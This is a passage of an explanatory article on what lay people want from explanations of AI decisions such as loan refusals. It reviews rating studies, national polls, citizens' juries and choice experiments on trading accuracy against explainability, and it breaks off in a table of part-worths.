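# What lay people want from explanations of AI decisions, and how their preferences are measured

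## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and what does it mean to want one?

An explanation of an AI decision is information that a person receives about how or why an AI system reached an output. Banks, insurers, employers and public bodies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who do. Most of the people affected are lay people, meaning they have no training in AI. Interest in explaining such systems goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s. It returned when institutions adopted far more complicated models, as Broniatowski (2021) recounts in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. Computer scientists can now produce many kinds of explanation, but which kinds lay people appear to want depends a good deal on how researchers ask them.

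*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a refused loan. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account, and a bank's automated system turns her down. Suppose the bank uses a very simple scoring model. An applicant gets one point for every $10,000 of yearly income and one for every $2,000 in the account, and the bank lends to anyone with 12 points or more. She has 5 + 2 = 7 points.

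### Six explanations of one refusal

The bank could truthfully send her any of these.

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might read |
|---|---|
| The data the system held | "We hold these details about you: age 32, yearly income $50,000, account balance $4,000." |
| The features that counted most | "The main reason for our decision was your low account balance. Your income also counted against you, but much less." |
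| A counterfactual | "If your account balance had been $14,000, we would have offered you the loan." |
| A similar past case | "An earlier borrower, aged 34, with an income of $52,000 and a balance of $3,500, fell behind on the repayments." |
| The exact rule | "We give one point per $10,000 of income and one per $2,000 in the account, and we lend at 12 points. You have 7." |
| A general account of the model | "Our system scores every applicant on income and account balance. We chose the weights by studying how past borrowers repaid." |

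She learns from the list of data what the bank knows about her, but not which of those data affected her score. For instance, the bank has her age, but her score does not depend on it.

A feature-based explanation lists the inputs that counted most when she is compared with some other case. If a typical successful applicant earns $60,000 and has $16,000 in the account, that applicant scores 14 points. She scores 7 points less, 6 because of her balance and 1 because of her income, so the explanation gives the balance as the main reason. SHAP, a popular method for complex models, divides this kind of gap among the inputs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a full refusal letter that a language model wrote from SHAP figures. That letter's applicant had asked for 48 months to repay, while the average among successful applicants was about 18, and the letter calls this "the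 single strongest driver of the denial".

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have been approved at £45,000. They look for the smallest change that reverses the outcome, but note that several changes may do it. In the points model, the applicant would have been approved with an income of $100,000 and the same balance, or with an income of $70,000 and $10,000 in the account, so somebody at the bank has to choose which change to print.

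The past case follows a pattern from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), which tested four styles of explanation on members of the British public. Three were versions of the feature-based, counterfactual and case-based styles. The fourth, called "demographic", gives outcome statistics for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

Rules are attractive because they are precise, but they can be hard to read. One credit rule in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) begins "IF checking_account <= 0.16 AND amount <= 0.06" and has three more conditions. Researchers call an explanation of one decision local and an explanation of the whole model global. The points rule is both because the model is very simple.

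### Simple models and complex ones

The bank can write all six messages without any special method because its model is a sum of two numbers. Anyone with the scoring rule can redo the calculation and check the letter against the result. Interpretability, which surveys often call "explainability", is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs, and this model is about as interpretable as a model can be.

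Now suppose the bank uses a random forest, in which hundreds of decision trees vote on each application. Nobody can follow that by eye, so the bank needs a second procedure to explain the decision afterwards. It feeds in altered versions of the application, records how the output changes, and summarises the pattern. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the summary must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, the bank could use it in place of the model. If the summary agrees with the model nine times in ten, one applicant in ten gets a misleading explanation.

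An explanation that approximates a model can match its predictions for the wrong reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an approximation that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A defendant would then read that race drove the score, even though the model didn't use race directly.

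Rudin argues that institutions should use simple models for serious decisions, and that doing so does not usually reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables, as credit files do. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), by contrast, describes an "interpretability tax" on accuracy, though it also notes that logistic regression and decision trees remain common in credit scoring. Many lenders could therefore explain a refusal by reading the model itself.

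Two models can agree about a person but yield different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. One model's explanation ranks prior convictions first (38%), while the other's ranks age first (42%). Researchers also do not agree on a single test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour in the case at hand. One common test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks that the output stays the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks that the output changes. Suppose a model refuses any applicant with a low balance or a low income, and an applicant has both. A letter that names only the balance does well on the first test but badly on the second, because the model still refuses the applicant for low income. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria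 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This is awkward for US lenders, who must by law give the "principal reasons" for a refusal.

Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. An applicant who learns that $14,000 would have been enough will probably assume that $15,000 is enough too, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has saved the money. She would be right on both counts under the points model but might be wrong on either under a random forest, and Günther and colleagues stress that she cannot tell from the letter which kind of model she faces. In an example they worked through with German credit data and a decision tree, the advice to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks held only as long as the applicant did not open a checking account.

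### Who is asking

A lay person may encounter the bank's system in any of three roles. The affected person is the applicant. The decision-maker is the loan officer, who sees the score and signs the letter, and who may know a lot about lending but nothing about AI. The observer is a citizen who reads about the system in a newspaper and has no application pending.

The applicant wants to know what she could change, or whether she has grounds for a complaint. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) treats contesting a decision as the central need of people in her position, and notes that loan staff have a weaker legal duty to look after her interests than a doctor has towards a patient. The loan officer wants to know whether to rely on the score for this application, and perhaps who is responsible if it is wrong. A citizen has little use for a counterfactual about one stranger's application,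 and cares more about how the whole system performs, including how often it errs and whether it treats some groups worse.

Other writers divide people into narrower groups, and developers and regulators have their own needs. Observers are included in official schemes such as the transparency standard IEEE P7001, which lists "wider public & bystanders" among its five groups, according to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025). *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) notes that one person may hold several roles. For example, a loan officer may also apply for a mortgage.

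Study participants often occupy a different role from the one the study is about, which affects how to interpret their answers. Binns and colleagues wanted to know how explanations affect people subject to automated decisions. Their participants read about Sarah, a fictional driver who did not qualify for the cheapest insurance, and rated whether she deserved it. They were answering as observers, and although their answers may resemble those of someone in Sarah's position, the experiment cannot establish that.

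### Why people ask for explanations at all

The social psychologist Fritz Heider wrote in 1958 that someone who finds sand on a desk will want to know how it got there, because they can't hope to control it without knowing the cause. Lombrozo (2011), in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, builds on this idea, arguing that explanations are valuable because they help people predict what will happen and intervene. Some of the support comes from experiments on learning. In one, adults studied two categories of alien robot. Those who had to explain why each robot belonged to its category were more likely to find a subtle rule that sorted every robot correctly than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied freely. If the loan applicant knows the balance counted most, she can guess how her next application will go and try to improve her chances.

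People ask mostly about what they did not expect. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of the social-science literature, adds that a why-question nearly always implies a comparison between what happened and something else that could have happened. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why she was refused rather than approved, and a counterfactual answers that question. But if she wants to know why she was refused when a colleague on the same salary was approved, she needs to hear how their applications differed, for example that the colleague had more savings.

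People also want explanations so that they can check whether a decision was fair. Binns and colleagues summarise research on human decisions, which finds that a thorough explanation helps people judge whether a procedure was fair, and that people who think the procedure was fair are more likely to think the outcome was too. This motive is stronger when a decision allocates scarce resources. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives jobs, loans and medical care as examples.

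People may not always want an explanation. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a framework by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein in which a person weighs whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. Any of these considerations can give a person reason not to want the information. This is a position paper without new data, but the framework could explain why an applicant might leave a refusal letter unread. Miller observes that an explainer, such as the bank, may want the listener's trust while the listener wants to understand, in which case a persuasive reason can serve the explainer better than the true one.

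### Describing a process and making sense of it

Broniatowski separates two things that the word "explanation" usually covers. When a car's check-engine light comes on, one can describe the process that triggered it (the car's computer detected irregularities in the fuel flow) or say what the light means for the driver (the car needs a mechanic). Broniatowski uses "explanation" only for the description of the process and calls the meaning an "interpretation".

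For the loan, the process is 5 + 2 = 7, which is less than 12. The meaning might be "you have too little saved for a loan of this size, so save more first". Broniatowski argues that developers need the process because they have to fix faults, while the public mostly needs the meaning. The argument draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people prefer to base decisions on the "gist", the simplest version of the facts that still makes a useful distinction. On this view, credit applicants want to know the lender's standards and whether they come close to meeting them.

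That is plausible, but the report is a review of psychological research and did not involve asking credit applicants. The meaning is also the easier part to get wrong. "Too little put by" is a human interpretation of a calculation that contains no concept of prudence, and a bank could attach an equally sensible-sounding interpretation to a model that works quite differently. In most surveys and in ordinary speech, "explanation" covers both senses, so a respondent who asks for one may mean either.

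### Wanting, using and benefiting

A stated preference is what people say they want or would choose when nothing real depends on the answer. A revealed preference is what can be inferred about their wants from their actual choices, clicks, time or payments. Nussberger and colleagues explicitly chose to study stated preferences. They reasoned that public debate about interpretable AI was running ahead of the technology, so policy had to be based on attitudes. This is a fair reason to study attitudes, but it leaves open whether the same respondents would read an explanation if they got one. Behaviour can also be hard to interpret, since a person may skip an explanation out of indifference or because a bank has hidden the link at the bottom of a long email.

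What people say they want from an explanation, what they use, and what helps them are separate questions, because people may want or use an explanation that doesn't help them. Researchers study what people say they want through rating scales, polls, citizens' juries and choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes. They study use through logs and what people will pay. They study benefit by setting tasks, such as predicting the system's next output or spotting its mistakes.

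Tasks are necessary because people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four. Their ratings fell after they tried to write the explanations. Self-reported understanding (how well people say they understand) is therefore a different measurement from tested understanding (how well they do on questions that require it).

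In a study of news recommendations that Binns and colleagues cite, readers said they wanted reasons for the recommendations but opened no more articles after getting them. This is early but weak evidence of a gap between saying one wants explanations and using them, since readers could have read the reasons with interest without opening more articles.

The loan example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the bank asks the applicant in advance what she would like to receive after a refusal, and she picks the counterfactual because she could act on it. The refusal comes with a link to all six explanations, but she expects more bad news and closes the message. When she later returns to it, she reads the general account of the model and feels that she understands. The explanation that would have helped her is the list of data, because somebody had typed her $14,000 balance as $4,000.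 With the correct figure, she would have 12 points and get the loan. Such errors may not be rare. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest from more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error.

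## How much do people say explanations matter, and would they give up accuracy for them?

The simplest way to find out whether people want explanations is to ask them to rate how important explanations are, on a scale with ends labelled, for example, "not at all important" and "extremely important". Nussberger and colleagues used such scales in five of their seven studies, and participants rated explanations as quite important. In the other two studies, where more explanation meant less accuracy, participants on average leaned towards accuracy. The seven studies had 2,475 participants, most of whom had no degree in computer science.

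### Ratings of importance

In 2019 the team recruited 170 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team told them that an AI is explainable if people can explain its decisions in non-technical terms. Each participant then read twenty short descriptions of real applications, ranging from parole reviews to photo albums. For each one, the researchers asked, "How important is it that the AI in this application is explainable ..." Participants answered on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important), with 3 meaning moderately important.

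The median answer was 4. The median was 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read about systems that make decisions and half about systems that only advise a person, but their ratings did not differ reliably. People therefore seem to care about explanations even when someone like the loan officer makes the final decision.

In January 2021, the researchers surveyed two more samples, 258 people in the US and 246 in the UK, each matching its country's mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups. This time they asked how important it was for the AI to be "understandable", in case the first result had depended on the word "explainable". The mean ratings were 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK. In both countries, high-stakes applications scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones, and applications that allocate something scarce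 scored nearly 0.6 points higher than the rest.

Those comparisons cannot show that stakes are the cause, because parole reviews and photo albums differ in many other ways. Almost every application that allocated something scarce also had high stakes, so the effects of scarcity and stakes were hard to separate. The next study therefore varied stakes and scarcity within each application. For example, participants considered an AI that decides who gets a flu vaccine when the flu was mild or deadly and when vaccine was plentiful or scarce. They did the same for hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. High stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other.

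This is good evidence that stakes and scarcity matter in their own right, although the sample was small. The researchers recruited 120 people and excluded 36 who twice failed a check of whether they understood the instructions. The remaining 84 could follow a definition of explainability and keep it in mind, so they may not be typical.

In all of these studies, participants had to assume that the AI performed accurately. Another 261 Americans rated the importance of an explanation for four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The average rating was at least 3.72 for every model, and only slightly lower for the more accurate ones. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, the ratings would probably fall more steeply, since the most accurate model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the least accurate. People may have other reasons for wanting explanations,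 or the rating scale may not be sensitive enough to show the difference.

### What a costless rating can show

Respondents can give explanation, accuracy, speed and privacy the top importance rating without having to say which they would give up. Someone who has never wondered how a bank scores applications may still feel it would be wrong to call an explanation of the scoring "not at all important".

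Ratings are still useful for comparisons. Some people give high ratings freely, but they do so for both photo albums and parole, so the difference between the two applications still reflects something about how people see them. The same is true of the mild flu and the deadly flu. The absolute level is much harder to interpret. A mean of 3.7 is between "moderately" and "extremely" important, but a bank cannot use it to work out how many extra mistakes or how much delay its customers would accept for an explanation, or how much they would pay for one.

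Polls that let people tick several boxes have the same weakness. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, asked 3,513 UK adults what would make them more comfortable with AI. Respondents could tick as many of eight options as they liked, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by NatCen, the research centre that ran the fieldwork. One option was "specific, clear information on how AI systems made a decision about you". According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 61% ticked it, compared with 72% for laws and regulations and 65% for a procedure for appealing to a human.

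The order suggests that explanations are one safeguard among several and not the most popular one. But respondents could tick both explanation and appeal, so researchers have to make them choose between the two to learn which they would keep if the bank provided only one.

### When explanation costs accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues made participants trade accuracy against explainability on a slider. One end represented an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other an AI that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The researchers told participants that people would ideally want both, but that a more accurate AI is often less explainable in practice. Participants moved the slider from the middle to the balance they preferred for vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats.

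Zero was the midpoint of the scale, and negative scores favoured accuracy over explanations. In the first study, 112 participants saw every combination of stakes and scarcity and averaged -0.36. In the second, 1,344 participants each saw only one combination and averaged -0.32. People leaned further towards accuracy when stakes were high, by 0.42 in the first study and 0.28 in the second. Scarcity had a similar but weaker effect.

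The average answer leaned only modestly towards accuracy. Judging by the published test statistics, it was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle, so a large minority of answers were probably on the explainability side. The effects of stakes and scarcity were even smaller, and the researchers call them "extremely small" in the second study. They suspect that people notice stakes more when they see a mild and a deadly flu side by side. When a further experiment didn't mention how much stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant.

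High stakes make people rate explanations as more important, and also make them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. Both can happen if high stakes raise the value of accuracy even more than the value of explanations. Suppose a person values an explanation at 2 and accuracy at 3 when the flu is mild, and values them at 4 and 6 when it is deadly. In the deadly case, they would rate the explanation as more important, because its value has risen from 2 to 4, but they would also move the slider towards accuracy, because accuracy's lead has grown from 1 to 2. Similarly, someone choosing a surgeon might say that a short wait is extremely important and still wait months for the better surgeon.

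The slider probably favoured accuracy somewhat. The researchers note that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made accuracy sound more attractive. The ends of the scale were also unequal, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless for sending vaccines to the right people however well it explains itself, while an accurate AI can do this even if nobody understands it. The slider also had no units, so a position slightly to one side of the middle does not show how many extra errors a person would tolerate.

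Nussberger and colleagues still find the result worrying. They borrow the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people obtain without understanding why they are right. A doctor who prescribes an effective drug without knowing how it works may not foresee a dangerous interaction with another drug. AI systems that nobody understands could similarly interact badly, and participants were most willing to give up understanding in the cases where such a failure would do the most harm.

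### A national poll with the opposite headline

By contrast, the two British institutes concluded from their 2024 poll that the public strongly prefers explanations over accuracy. They report that 62% of people think an explanation should always accompany an AI decision, and that only 8% think accuracy is more important than an explanation.

The poll has a better sample than most of the studies in this field. NatCen originally selected its panel members at random, and 62% of the 5,650 it invited took part. Interviewers reached 222 respondents by telephone, so the poll included people who avoid online surveys. Mechanical Turk workers, by contrast, volunteer for online tasks and may be unusually comfortable with technology. The doubts about the poll's result concern the question respondents were asked.

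Respondents first read that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than humans can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how a system made a decision. They then picked which of four statements was closest to their own opinion. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) gives the four statements in full. It covers an earlier wave of the poll, with 4,010 respondents in Britain.

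| Statement, in short | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|
| The most accurate decision is more important than an explanation | 10% |
| In some circumstances there should be an explanation, even if that makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
| There should always be an explanation, even if that makes all AI decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans, not computers, should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

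The last statement combines a wish for a human to decide with a wish for an explanation. Someone who wants a human to decide might choose it while caring little about the explanation. Someone else might be happy with a computer's decision but insist on a proper explanation, and would have to weigh this statement against the third. The last statement is also the only one that offers an explanation without mentioning any loss of accuracy, which makes it easy to agree with.

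In 2024, 37% of respondents chose the statement about humans, and the institutes include them in the 62%. The remaining 25 points are presumably the people who wanted an explanation from the AI in every case, even if that made it less accurate. In the same poll, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, so many of the 37% may have been objecting to AI making decisions at all.

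NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary of the 2024 poll, gives 31% instead of 37%. This matches the 2022 share, so the summary probably repeats the old number, and the 37% in the institutes' own report is safer to use. The institutes say that preferences changed little between the two waves. But if the 62% is the sum of the last two statements, the 2022 equivalent is 22 + 31 = 53%, and a rise of nine points is not that small. Most of the rise would come from the statement about humans, which again suggests growing unease about automation more than growing demand for explanations.

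In 2022, 58% of respondents chose one of the three statements under which an AI might decide. Of these, 45% wanted an explanation in some circumstances, 38% always wanted one and 17% put accuracy first. Nobody knows how the people who preferred human decisions would have answered if they had been limited to these three statements. In 2024, wanting an explanation in some circumstances was the most popular of all four statements among people aged 18 to 34, while those aged 55 and over most often chose human decision-makers.

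Only 8% of the public put accuracy first in the poll, but the average participant leaned towards accuracy on the slider. This is probably partly because the two measures put different amounts of accuracy at risk. Poll respondents had just read about systems that aim to be more accurate than humans, so a "less accurate" AI could still sound quite good. On the slider, the explanation end represented an AI that got everything wrong.

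Many poll respondents also seem to take accuracy for granted. When the institutes asked in 2024 about AI that assesses loan applicants, 54% were concerned that it would be difficult to understand how decisions are reached, but only 25% that it would be less accurate than bank staff. For cancer scans, the figures were 41% and 23%. People who already expect the system to be right have little reason to choose the statement that puts accuracy first. The trade-off question was also about AI decisions in general, so respondents may have had different uses in mind, such as loans or cancer scans.

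### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small group of people, broadly representative of the population, who spend several days learning about a policy question before voting on it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries that met for five days each in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. They considered the question "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less ..."

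Each jury had 18 members, who received £500 for the week. Most had answered an advertisement on a job website. From 451 applicants, the organisers chose people who together resembled the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the public's existing views about automated decisions, so that enthusiasts would not dominate. The jurors heard and could question expert witnesses, some of whom argued for a position while others gave a neutral account. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

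On the third and fourth days, the jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and a criminal justice case that depended on whether a person would reoffend. For each use, they compared an expert system, which follows rules people have written, with a random forest and a deep learning system, a complex model whose workings are especially hard to follow. They discussed the three systems in small groups and voted anonymously.

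| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Below a human expert | Full: one can trace the reasoning from start to end | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| Random forest | Equal to a human expert | Partial: which variables matter, but not how | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| Deep learning | Better than a human expert | None | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

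In the two medical cases, the jurors voted overwhelmingly for the most accurate system, knowing it would give no explanation. In recruitment, most of them chose the compromise. In criminal justice, the system with a full explanation won the most votes, even though it was less accurate than a human expert. The organisers picked the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, and real systems may not differ this way.

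The jurors' reasons were largely about what a person could do with the explanation. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where people need to know that they have won, not the order in which the balls came up. Jurors also pointed out that doctors don't usually explain their diagnosis to stroke patients. But a rejected job applicant could use feedback to do better next time, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice, and thought explanations would help people spot and challenge the bias. Some saw less need for accuracy in recruitment because there may be no single best person for a job.

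High stakes alone therefore do not lead people to favour accuracy. A decision about whether someone is likely to reoffend has serious consequences for that person and perhaps for future victims, yet only eight of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. The slider studies varied stakes within an application and found a small shift towards accuracy, but the juries compared whole domains, which also differ in how far people trust the data and whether anyone can act on the reasons.

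The jurors' ratings of how important explanations are also differ from those that Nussberger and colleagues collected. Only 28% of jurors thought it very or fairly important for a stroke patient to receive an explanation, and 36% for a kidney patient, compared with 67% for a job applicant and 72% in the criminal justice case. Nussberger's participants considered explainability more important for allocating vaccines than for hiring. The wording may account for some of the difference. The jurors were asked about an individual receiving an explanation, while Nussberger's participants were asked whether the AI should be explainable, which could mean explainable to a doctor or an inspector. The jurors had also spent days thinking about the possible drawbacks of explanations, which probably lowered their ratings.

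Two juries of 18 people are too small to estimate a country's views precisely. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split their votes equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the random forest, although both juries had followed the same programme. The medical votes were far more one-sided, and similar in both cities, so they are less likely to have depended on who happened to be on each jury.

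The witnesses may also have influenced the juries. For the medical cases, the juries heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. A rejected job applicant might have argued more forcefully for explanations, or might have complained about inaccurate decisions.

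In the medical cases, the jurors preferred accuracy by a wide margin. The institutes' 2023 report nevertheless cites these juries as finding that people prioritise explainability over accuracy, which is true, at most, of the criminal justice case. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a right to an explanation in all circumstances might not match what citizens want, and recommended separate rules for different domains.

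### Choosing a system for an organisation

A larger online experiment also found a difference between medicine and other domains, but suggests that it is much smaller. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), asked 468 people to imagine choosing an AI system for an organisation. System A was right in 75% of cases and fully transparent, system B was right in 85% and partly transparent, and system C was right in 95% but not transparent at all. Each participant chose a system for one purpose: diagnosing an eye disease from scans, screening job applicants, scoring credit or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

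The published mean and standard deviation imply that about a third of participants overall chose each system. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high for the eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as for the rehabilitation programme. The fitted model implies that roughly 43% chose system C for the eye disease and 29% for hiring. Among the jurors, the figures were around 90% for medicine and 25% for recruitment.

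Several differences between the two designs might explain the gap. Hunsicker's participants spent about two minutes on their choice, without hearing witnesses or discussing it. They had also read that all three systems were already in use in similar settings, so system A may have seemed good enough, whereas the jurors' expert system was worse than a human expert. An eye disease may also seem less urgent than a stroke. An experiment would need to vary these features separately to show which of them matters.

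Hunsicker and colleagues also tested whether wording affects the choice. Half of the participants read accuracy rates, such as 95%, and the other half read the equivalent error rates, such as 5%. The researchers expected error rates to push people towards the most accurate system but found no reliable difference, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. However, people who read accuracy rates considered their chosen system more competent and trusted it more, by nearly 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

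The effect of accountability is also unclear. Some participants read that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it. Others read that their choice would only feed into a final decision. In the initial analysis, the odds of favouring accuracy were 1.45 times as high in the accountable group. But the effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded 106 participants who misreported whether they had been in that group, and the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

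Differences between people were easier to detect. In exploratory results, those who tend to trust automated systems preferred accuracy, while those who enjoy exploring technology preferred transparency. A company that consults only customers who enjoy exploring technology might therefore overestimate how much transparency the rest want. Purpose, wording and accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so most of the disagreement about accuracy and transparency was between people who had read the same description.

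### Does it matter whose decision it is?

Hunsicker's participants chose on behalf of an organisation, and poll respondents mostly answer as observers. People subject to the decision might have different preferences. Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz, in *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions* (2026), tested this with AI that helps doctors assess medical risks. Their participants read the cases as a neutral observer, the affected patient or the attending physician. Those who took the patient's perspective preferred accuracy over explainability more strongly than the others did.

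The conference abstract reports the direction of this difference but not its size. If the difference is substantial, polls of observers understate how much patients care about accuracy. An earlier exploratory experiment by Nussberger and colleagues found no difference between the perspectives of a patient and the person responsible for the decision, but it concerned attitudes towards interpretability in general. Patients may value an explanation as much as doctors do and still be less willing to risk a wrong diagnosis to get one.

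People who imagine being a patient may answer differently from people who are ill, and the finding may not extend beyond medicine. A refused loan applicant can act on the reasons for the decision in ways that a stroke patient cannot, so taking the applicant's perspective might plausibly move people towards explanation instead.

### Must accuracy and interpretability conflict?

All of these trade-off questions assume that a more interpretable system is often, or always, less accurate. Rudin, as described earlier, denies that this is usually true for data made up of meaningful variables, such as credit files. The researchers who put the questions to the public also allow for exceptions. Nussberger and colleagues say that the conflict arises often but not necessarily, and Hunsicker and colleagues say that it depends on circumstances such as the domain and the available resources. Van der Veer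 and colleagues note that relatively simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones in healthcare too.

People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. A complex model can capture patterns that involve hundreds of inputs at once, which no short rule can express. If the outcome depends on such patterns, a simple model will make more mistakes. This is probably true of eye scans, since a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody can write a readable rule about thousands of them. Credit scoring is often closer to a second kind of task, where the outcome depends mostly on a few variables that add up, as in the points model for loans. In such tasks, a complex model can improve accuracy only a little.

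If that is right, the conflict is weakest in some of the areas where people most want explanations. Hunsicker's participants were more inclined to choose transparency for credit scoring than for eye scans, and a lender may be able to offer it with little loss of accuracy. The conflict is more likely to be real in medical imaging, where people mostly seem willing to do without the explanation. This is only a rough pattern, because matching kidneys to patients also relies on records with meaningful variables, and nobody has measured how much accuracy a simpler model would lose in each of the jurors' cases.

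The bank could keep the complex model and explain its decisions afterwards, but Hunsicker and colleagues doubt that this resolves the conflict, since somebody then has to check that the explanation is correct. The bank would be giving up some of the explanation's faithfulness to the model instead of some accuracy. None of the surveys and experiments described here asked people whether they would accept that trade-off, although many organisations now offer it. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest running a simple model alongside the complex one and showing users both results. Where the two agree, the simple model at least gives a reason people can follow, though it may not be the complex model's reason.

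Organisations may also claim a conflict between accuracy and explanation that does not exist. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case from the Covid-19 pandemic in which administrators were placed ahead of frontline health workers in the queue for vaccines. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. The officials could have explained it without making it less accurate. A survey might well have found that the public would accept an unexplained system for such a serious decision if it were more accurate, but that finding would not have excused the lack of an explanation here.

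## What do choice experiments show about the value people put on explanations?

Unlike rating scales, choice experiments make people trade one feature off against another. Researchers then infer from their choices how much each feature mattered. Market researchers developed the method, called conjoint analysis, for products such as chocolate bars, whose buyers may not know how they weigh sweetness against calories.

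Two large experiments on AI seem to contradict each other. Participants in Denmark gave an explanation at least three times as much weight as performance, while those in Germany gave up transparency for a few percentage points of effectiveness. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the options the researchers offered.

### From choices to part-worths

In a choice experiment, people can choose between explanations, as in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), or between whole AI systems that differ in how well their decisions are explained. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danish adults, sampled to represent the population, to choose between whole systems.

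They first held two focus groups, then used these and earlier research to choose six attributes, or features in which hospital AI systems might differ. Each attribute had two or three levels. For explanation, the levels were "equally explainable as physician's decision", less explainable than a physician's decision, and no explanation.

Each respondent then completed 12 choice tasks. Each task showed three AI systems with different combinations of attribute levels, and respondents picked the one they preferred for their own diagnosis or treatment, or "None of these". The researchers varied the attributes independently so that they could separate the effect of explainability on people's choices from, for example, the effect of having a physician in charge.

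To analyse the choices, researchers assume that each system has a utility for each person, a number that expresses how attractive it is:

utility = sum of the part-worths of the system's levels + error

The part-worth utility of a level is an estimate of how much that level contributes to the system's appeal. The error covers whatever the researchers cannot observe, such as a misread line or a bad memory of a hospital. People know their own utilities and choose the option with the highest one, as *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) explains, but researchers see only the choice, so part of the utility looks random to them.

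Under a standard assumption about how the errors vary, the logit formula gives the probability that a person chooses system A over system B:

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)))

Here V is the sum of a system's part-worths, without the error term. With more than two options, the denominator includes a term for each one. Two systems with the same V each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A's chance is 73% if its V is higher by 1 and 88% if it is higher by 2.

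Software estimates the part-worths that best fit people's choices. Twelve choices reveal little about one person, so Ploug and colleagues used hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each respondent's part-worths partly from the other respondents' choices. The averages were as follows.

| Attribute | Levels and their part-worths | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician responsible (1.900); AI system responsible (-1.900) | 3.800 |
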